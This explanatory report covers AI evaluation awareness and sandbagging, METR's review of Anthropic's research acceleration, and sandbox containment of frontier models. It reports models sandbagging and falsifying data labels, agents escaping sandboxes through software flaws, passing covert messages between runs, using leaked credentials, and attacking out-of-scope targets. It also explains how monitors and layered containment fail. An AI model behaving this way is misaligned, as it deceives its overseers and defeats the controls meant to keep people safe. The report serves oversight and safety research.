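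Apollo and OpenAI reported a much larger effect in September 2025. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that OpenAI published in March 2026, traces the effect to a stretch of reinforcement learning in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This stretch came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's abilities. During it, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model expressed awareness of being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This kind of awareness stayed at zero on tests of ability, but metagaming, the broader category of reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work, increased on both kinds of test.

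Hobbhahn also describes an experiment on whether this reasoning affects what a model does. The model engaged in more covert misbehavior when researchers deleted evaluation-aware passages from its reasoning, and less when they inserted such passages. Awareness explained only part of the behavior, and he doesn't know whether the rest had other causes or whether the model was also aware in ways it hadn't written down.

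The o3 research also measured sandbagging that nobody had requested. In one scenario, the model takes a question-and-answer test and learns that a high score will have unwelcome consequences, such as its developers removing some of its abilities and not deploying it. The researchers gave it no goal that these consequences would threaten, but telling it about them did supply a motive to fail. The model sandbagged in 1.7% of samples at the end of the ability-focused training, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released did so in 10.8%. This is evidence that a released model will sometimes underperform when it has a reason to, but it does not show that a model would secretly fail a real test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's evidence about Astra's sandbagging, by contrast, comes from tests in which the company told it to underperform.

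Awareness of being tested is common in the models of 2026. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra and found that it expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 27.7% at very high effort. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model expressed significantly more awareness than earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic also found more awareness in that model than in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, although one automated testing tool showed the opposite and Anthropic believes the tool was wrong.

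These percentages are hard to compare. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo had found awareness in 16% of samples from Sol and 43% from a version of GPT-5.5, well above the 27.7% in the Astra system card. According to the card, Apollo couldn't see Sol's chain of thought, which makes the 16% difficult to interpret. Rates may also change with the version of the model, the amount of reasoning and the choice of tests. Some models seem to label almost everything a test. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, labeled essentially every episode in three test environments an evaluation. To learn whether a model can tell tests from real work, researchers also need to know how often it mistakes real work for a test.

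Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehavior to be substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often recognized that it was in a test and because the testing period was short. In a simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100.

A simple calculation shows how much test awareness could distort the results. Suppose a model never misbehaves in the fraction *a* of tests it recognizes, but misbehaves at a rate *m* when it believes the situation is real. Testers will then observe a rate of (1 − *a*) × *m*. If Astra recognized half of the data-labeling tests, the observed 0.17% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.34%, which is still very low. If it recognized 99% of them, mostly without mentioning it, the true rate would be 17%. The awareness that Apollo could see would therefore require only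 a modest correction, so the main concern is awareness that the model doesn't write down.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it recognises that the targets are simulated, the 60 runs overstate the danger. But other developers' models have attacked real systems after mistaking them for simulated ones, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated offers little protection.

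Awareness of being tested doesn't always explain bad behaviour. In *Training Natural Schemers*, versions of Kimi that had been given further training broke the rules when no monitor was present. They were more confident in those runs that the interaction was real, so a belief that the situation was a game doesn't explain why they broke the rules.

Recognizing a test may also slightly raise an ability score. After work on evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected the model's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, because the model had reached some answers by unintended routes. In one setup, Anthropic flagged 11 such cases, blocked the leaked answers and reran the problems. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

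### Remedies

Further training is the best-tested remedy for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it now, training models on examples from the test itself. The false alarms that misled the blue team matter less if the goal is to estimate what a model could do. When training raises an honest model's score, the developer still learns that the model can reach the higher level.

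The method requires someone who can write a correct answer. Nobody should write one for a novel biological weapon, and on some research problems the model may be better than every available expert. Reinforcement learning can replace written examples only if the model sometimes succeeds and the tester can recognize when it does. Outside testers also need enough time and the developer's permission to train the model. Apollo had three days with Astra, two of them with high-volume access and a visible chain of thought.

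The obvious answer to evaluation awareness is more realistic tests, which are hard to build. Hobbhahn explains that testers must now adapt their scenarios to the model's beliefs, including false ones. One of OpenAI's o4-mini models wouldn't accept that a successor called o4 or o5 could exist, so Apollo had to change the whole setup. Hobbhahn also worries that any remedy might make awareness less visible without making it less common.

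OpenAI found that, in a scenario that tempted o3 to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of the ability-focused training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that as metagaming increased across a series of OpenAI models, the models reasoned about the test at such length that it became hard to attribute their final choices to any one motive. Visible signs of reward-seeking could therefore stay flat or decline even as the tendency grows.

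To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI built one from 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending with simulated tools. When a judge model compared real records with Astra's simulated ones, it mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Even so, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models.

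A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehavior. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had expressed awareness of being tested, which is good evidence that its better behavior wasn't just a response to tests it had openly recognized. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level. With zero cases in 54,218, we can be 95% confident that the true rate on such tasks is below about 1 in 18,000, but only for misbehavior that the monitor can recognize.

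Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that don't appear in its output. A probe is a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity. In the auditing game, deception probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger but also reacted to harmless quirks in other models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Several other techniques looked promising afterward, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, which made the task much easier.

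Altering a model's internal activity can be more informative than reading it. Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic weakened features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if awareness of being tested had been restraining it. Testers could use this method to estimate how a model acts when it is less suspicious, although questions remain about cause and effect. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* applies a similar approach to hidden ability, intervening in the components that determine which parts of a text a model draws on. Such methods are largely unproven on models that hide something of their own accord, because researchers have few known cases to test them on. OpenAI nonetheless argues in its *Safety overview* (2026)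 of Astra that the model's results make it important to develop auditing techniques that don't depend on the chain of thought.

The remaining option is to compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses, far below the rates in its alignment tests. This comparison can reveal that a test is unrepresentative, but only after the model is in use. It is also better at finding bad behavior than hidden ability, because few ordinary tasks call for dangerous skills. A model that had concealed such a skill in testing could be used for months without revealing it.

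## Keeping track of unreleased models

Outside testers can only measure the models they have access to, which rarely include a developer's newest one. Employees use a new model while the company is still testing it and adding safeguards, and by the time customers get it, the company may be well into training the next one. The most capable model at any moment is therefore usually one the public has not seen.

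In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had at least three unreleased models, which METR knew by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that all three were better than any model the public had seen. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) OpenAI had one too, the research prototype behind the July break-in.

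Developers use their models much more heavily than customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the difference in computing power at something like 10,000 times. The figure is rough, but even a much smaller difference would matter, because a model achieves more with more attempts and time. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anyone who judges the company by its public products will underestimate both its models and what it gets out of them.

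Testing before release comes too late for some risks, as METR argued in January 2025. Anthropic's risk reports help, since they also cover unreleased models. But a risk report needs a cut-off date, and the company keeps training models after that date, including while it writes the report and during any outside review.

Anthropic's first report, in February 2026, shows how quickly this can matter. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. By the time METR (2026) published this review on May 8, Anthropic had brought out the much stronger Mythos Preview.

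### What Anthropic reported in August

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, covering the company's models up to July 15. Mowshowitz remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. One part of the report deals with automated research, where the worry is that AI could speed up the development of better AI, which would speed it up further, until dangerous abilities appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

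Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for this risk. Models reach it if they could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" in research fields where rapid progress might threaten international security, as quoted by hugobowne in *Autonomy Threat Models*. The August report describes this acceleration as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates," according to SiliconANGLE. By the time its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made them much harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development.

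Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold and rated the risk low. It reported scores of 62.8% and 50.3% on full automation, against a mark of 85%. These scores are fairly good evidence that the models could not replace Anthropic's researchers, but they are little evidence of how much the models speed up research, because researchers with AI assistants could double their pace long before the assistants could do the work alone.

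Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to a Benzinga article carried by Webull. The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on judgment about its own pace of work, and invited METR to examine the question.

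### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. METR's team had not expected to find much. In its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR says a clear acceleration would be surprising because research tends to bring diminishing returns and AI progress depends on growth in computing power. To produce a clear acceleration, some other input would probably have had to grow remarkably.

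Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, forecasts for a future model, and data on training efficiency, training compute (computing power), staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive. It worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know the most about measuring the company's acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

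The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and the rate roughly doubled in almost every version.

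The unreleased models affected this result. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the Haiku estimate because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had concluded from public evidence that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and its strength might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. Mowshowitz thinks this reading is still possible based on the public models alone, but that the internal ones rule it out.

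METR's overall judgment is less precise than the index. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. Most of the METR staff on the project share this view, though some disagreement remains.

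### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Anthropic is using more compute, but its use was already growing each year before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier rate of progress. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

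Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which weakens this timing as evidence. It claims that AI's share has since grown.

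Interviews supported that view. One researcher described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

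A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers, and AI makes people 12 times as fast at everything else. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its original time, so the research moves only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) made a related argument in July, based on how much code Anthropic produces. Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about code quality is hard to check. His figure also covers only the output of individual researchers, not how fast models improve.

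Claude still works mostly as an assistant. Anthropic rates each kind of research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On this scale, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share was below 1% in February. Claude is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measures, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

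METR found no significant shortage of compute, data or ideas for better algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold

On November 5, METR published its assessment of the acceleration and a review of the automated-research part of the August report. For the review, METR read both the public version of the report and a private one. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." It thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold but posed a low catastrophic risk.

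The two parts of this verdict are compatible. Anthropic set the threshold to give itself time to prepare, so its preparations should be finished by the time the threshold is crossed. A company whose human researchers work twice as fast with AI help still has people in charge of the research.

Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold depends heavily on how one reads its wording. The phrase "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" seems to refer to a comparison between the present pace and the pace before AI sped up the work. The statement that work was not moving twice as fast "as it would without AI" compares the present pace with the pace Anthropic would manage today without AI. These comparisons give different answers if anything besides AI has sped up the research.

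Suppose Anthropic moves at twice its old pace and AI causes 80% of the increase. Without AI, it would move at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplies its speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic would then have reached the threshold on the first reading but not the second. If the overall speedup were 3, METR's higher figure, and AI still caused 80% of the increase, AI would multiply the company's speed by about 2.1, and Anthropic would have reached the threshold on both readings. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, it would have missed the threshold on both.

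The August report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2." According to Rodriguez, METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was literally correct, but no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold.

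I would expect this problem with any threshold that depends on a rate of progress.

A developer has to choose a baseline period and a measure of progress, and a small change in either can move the result across the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings depended on the redacted material. For comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, says the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those it marks.

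METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who cannot see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding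 up the research.

His argument about a roadmap is reasonable, since a description of what speeds up AI research would be useful to every rival. That is a reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a government body. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Despite the redactions, METR published a conclusion that undercut Anthropic's August report, which is some evidence that the arrangement left METR independent.

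### Objections to METR's estimate

The strongest objection Rodriguez has seen comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who reads the benchmark scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually produce a one-time jump in ability. Once Ord allows for that jump, the remaining progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Over a year, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 is roughly six months of progress at the old rate, which on his reading came from the size of Mythos.

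Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. This may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it as an answer to Ord's objection. Ord's figure also falls within the range that METR would not find surprising.

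Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals had. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, part of the increase is a return to normal. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

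The index could also overstate or understate progress on work outside the benchmarks. Like time horizons, it favors tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. But METR found signs that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. For example, scores in mathematics have not risen much faster even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

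Several researchers changed their minds anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said he had been seriously wrong. These researchers could not see most of METR's evidence either, so their reactions depend partly on how reliable they think METR is.

### The cost of 113 days

The review that found the July models low in catastrophic risk appeared long after the cut-off date for those models:

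| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Model 2 finishes training |
| July 15 | Cut-off date for Anthropic's report |
| August 12 | METR begins its work at Anthropic |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes its report |
| August–September | Model 3 finishes training |
| September–October | Model 4 finishes training |
| October 29 | METR ends its work at Anthropic |
| November 5 | METR publishes its assessment and review |

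Anthropic published 30 days after the cut-off, and METR's review followed 83 days later. Two more models finished training during those 113 days. METR used data from these newer models to assess the pace of progress, but its verdict of low risk applied to the models from July. A reader on November 5 could not learn from that verdict how dangerous Model 4 was.

Because progress has accelerated, more of it now happens during the same delay. At twice the old pace, 113 days bring as much progress as 226 days used to, or about seven and a half months. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old pace, they bring about five months' worth, and at 3 times, about eleven. A reporting schedule that was adequate in 2024 can therefore be too slow now.

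Anthropic also publicly released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, four days after METR published, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Publishing figures more often would shorten the delay. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies regularly publish measurements like its index of how much research AI leads, though it acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. Developers can also forecast a model's abilities before it exists. Anthropic included such forecasts in the data it gave METR, and a company that acts on them can start preparing before training ends.

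McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy and what new safety and security steps it is taking. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its own threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

Investors may see this as good news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing as putting self-improving AI at the core of its business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals without it. The policy treats the same development as a reason for much stronger security, enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has said only that it is evaluating the implications of crossing the line, not what it will do now.

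## What it takes to contain a model

A developer has to run a new model long before anyone has finished assessing it. Until that assessment is finished, safety depends mostly on where the model runs and what it can reach from there. Lampson (1973) described an older version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote and worries that it will pass the data to the program's owner. He called a program confined if it could not transmit information to any program except its caller.

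Lampson treated confinement as a constraint that someone imposes on a running program, not a property of the program itself. A confined program may stop working, but it must not be able to leak information. He also pointed out that a customer can see wrong answers, while a leak usually leaves no sign.

The simplest way to confine a program is total isolation, in which it never calls any other program. Lampson considered this "quite impractical," because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which the customer must also confine any program it calls that the customer doesn't trust. The chain of calls has to end in software that the customer does trust, and that software has to block every route out.

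Lampson sorted these routes into storage that an outsider can read, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. A program might, for example, signal to an outsider through its effect on the computer's speed. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones slows the system unreasonably.

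Containing a frontier model means keeping its effects within the environment and scope that its developer authorized. This takes more than preventing information leaks, because a model can also do harm by acting on other systems. If the model cannot reach anything outside what was authorized, containment holds however the model behaves. Otherwise, containment depends on the model not acting outside its authorization, or on someone stopping it in time.

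Lampson also assumed that a confined program keeps nothing from one use to the next. This isn't true during training, which adjusts a model according to how its earlier runs scored. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training for probing their surroundings and using tools in unintended ways, and that this behavior became more common over one training run. A weak boundary during training can therefore make a model more likely to test boundaries later.

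### Four ways containment fails

Containment can fail in four ways:

- Someone leaves a path open by mistake, which is a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet because an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly open to it.
- The model breaks through a closed boundary, which is an escape. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages.
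- The model uses a permitted channel for something else. OpenAI's agents had earlier used the package service, with credentials that OpenAI gave them, to leave messages for one another.
- The model uses authorized access beyond its scope. In a UK AISI test with internet access deliberately switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, as OpenAI reported.

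A single incident can involve both an open path and a repurposed channel. On September 20, an OpenAI agent sent questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up internet addresses. The service should not have been forwarding such requests to the outside, which made it an open path, and the agent used it for something other than looking up addresses, which made it a repurposed channel. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the incident as a breakout from a secure environment, but OpenAI attributes it to a misconfiguration, and it was not an escape by the definitions above.

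The repair depends on whether the model exploited a software flaw or crossed a path that a wrong setting left open. Fixing software flaws doesn't correct wrong settings, and even a check of every setting would miss an undiscovered flaw. Escaping through a flaw is evidence of skill. Crossing an open path requires much less skill, but it may reveal a lack of restraint if the model knew it was leaving its assigned task.

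### The layers of containment

Developers try to prevent these failures with several layers of protection. One is isolation, in which the model runs on the developer's servers while a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) carries out its commands. If the model damages or takes over that machine, the damage should stop there.

Limits on outgoing traffic determine what the machine can contact. The cautious approach is to block all outgoing traffic except to a short list of destinations. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default as part of a security drive that began in April 2026.

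Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do with the services it is allowed to contact. A password or digital key should give access only to what the task requires, and ideally each run should have its own. Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one credential for the package service, which agents in separate runs then used to build their message board.

A stated scope tells the model which targets and actions belong to the task. It offers no protection against a model that ignores it, but it can separate acceptable uses of the internet from unacceptable ones, which a network filter that permits access can't easily do. The wording also matters. In UK AISI's simulated challenges, a more explicit ban on internet access almost eliminated Astra's attacks on outside targets. In a test that OpenAI built after the July break-in, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more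 than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions.

Live monitoring looks for whatever the other layers failed to prevent. It takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Monitoring limits damage only if a person or program has the power to stop a run; otherwise, it can only record what went wrong.

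### When several layers fail together

Suppose each of three layers fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If there is also a 1% chance of a shared cause that defeats all three, the chance of a joint failure rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 1.0001%. Three layers are then hardly better than one, and a fourth would add almost nothing if the same cause could defeat it too.

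The difference grows with the number of runs. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one joint failure is about 0.1% if the layers are independent. If a shared cause affects 1% of runs at random, a joint failure is almost certain. A shared cause can also be permanent, such as a design mistake. There is then a 1% chance that the mistake exists, and if it does, none of the 1,000 runs has any protection.

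Designers can easily give layers of containment a shared cause of failure by accident. OpenAI controlled each container's network connections separately from the container itself, but the containers could reach the package service, which had its own connection to the internet. An agent that could exploit the service did not have to defeat the network controls. Several layers can also fail together if one administrator account controls them or if the designers made the same false assumption about all of them.

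OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in recommends overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit intrusions, and advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust. Anthropic admitted that in the tests that led to its own incidents, it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense," which was the configuration of the test environment.

The model's own ability is the hardest shared cause of failure to remove. A model skilled enough to defeat a network filter is also more likely than other models to defeat a virtual machine, whereas random faults in the two are independent. A developer that underestimates the model will probably make every layer too weak.

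### Building the sandbox before measuring the model

A developer needs a sandbox that can contain the model at its most capable, but the developer runs the test to find out how capable the model is. Better elicitation makes this problem worse, because a tester who gives the model good tools, plenty of time and no safeguards is trying to get a stronger performance than anyone has yet seen from it.

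OpenAI had faced this problem before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated its sandbox, but that the agents got around it by combining several previously unknown flaws. Such testing shows only whether a sandbox can contain the attackers who took part in the test.

When progress is gradual, a developer can start from what it knows about its last model and assume that the new one is only a little stronger. But Astra defeated ten times as many of OpenAI's containment challenges as its predecessor, Sol, so a sandbox that held against every attempt by Sol might not have held against Astra.

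Anthropic recommends letting the new model attack the sandbox before the real test begins. The tester first has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tells it to try to get out, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second one. The second sandbox has to hold too, but it doesn't have to support any useful work, so its builders can make it far more restrictive than the first.

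Anthropic also advises partners to do this testing at length, because an evaluation may consist of hundreds or thousands of runs. Even after 300 failed escape attempts, the true success rate could be just under 1%, and at that rate an evaluation with 1,000 serious attempts could produce nearly ten escapes. An ordinary evaluation would produce fewer, because most of its runs won't include a serious attempt. But the calculation assumes a constant success rate, and agents that share what they learn can improve with each failure.

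OpenAI tried this approach on a large scale after September 20. It assigned teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking skills, to attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave the agents source code and configuration details, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. Some of these tasks communicated through shared processor hardware without a network connection, which is a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

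In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. There may still be routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would catch, so the claim of containment depends partly on the monitors. It also depends on the agents having tried their hardest and reported what they found. OpenAI has acknowledged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly holding back.

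### Useful work needs connections

OpenAI's agents could reach a package service because many programming tasks require software that isn't already on the machine. OpenAI kept its own copies of software packages so that agents wouldn't have to contact public servers directly. Research tasks often require the web, so the company also let some runs read web pages through a controlled cache. According to OpenAI's technical report, these rules balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

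Cutting off an agent's access can create new problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that linked to files on the internet. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and tried to break into the package service, one of the few tools it had. A sealed environment is safer when an agent can complete its work inside it. Sealing can also make an environment look artificial, which makes the agent more likely to recognize that it is being evaluated.

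After the July break-in, some security experts called for complete separation from the internet. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos, quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, argued that such a test belongs in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objects that air-gapping AI data centers would require companies to station research teams there, and he doubts that the added security would be worth it, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that training requires many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments.

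Pilling and Adler can both be right. Pilling was discussing a hacking test on a model without its usual safeguards, where a small team could tolerate a lot of inconvenience. Adler's objection concerns entire data centers, where the same restrictions would slow down nearly everyone at the company. Even a hacking test usually needs one link between the sandbox and the model, because the model runs on other computers and has to send commands to the sandbox.

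OpenAI removed live internet access from frontier training and built what it calls an offline world, a large stored copy of web content that agents can search and browse without contacting real sites. The agent that reached the chatbot on September 20 had found a way out of this offline world, and OpenAI strengthened the environment before resuming training on October 1. OpenAI announced its policy on October 23, about two weeks after Anthropic had started limiting its newest models' access to the live internet.

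The offline environment still has some connections to the outside. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept them for performance measurements, logging and identity checks. OpenAI's attacking agents found flaws in almost every one of these services. Some connections are hard to avoid because people have to be able to watch a run and stop it. This need limits how fully a developer can isolate a model, and the software that carries the monitoring data has to be as trustworthy as Lampson's operating system.

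### Anthropic's standards for outside testers

Both companies published new containment standards in August 2026. Anthropic's apply to every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards.

The isolation rule mainly addresses paths left open by mistake, which caused the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. Tests should run without internet access by default, with the link to the model as the only outside connection. Testers should verify this before every evaluation and keep the digital keys for that link outside the sandbox. Having the model attack the sandbox beforehand also addresses escapes.

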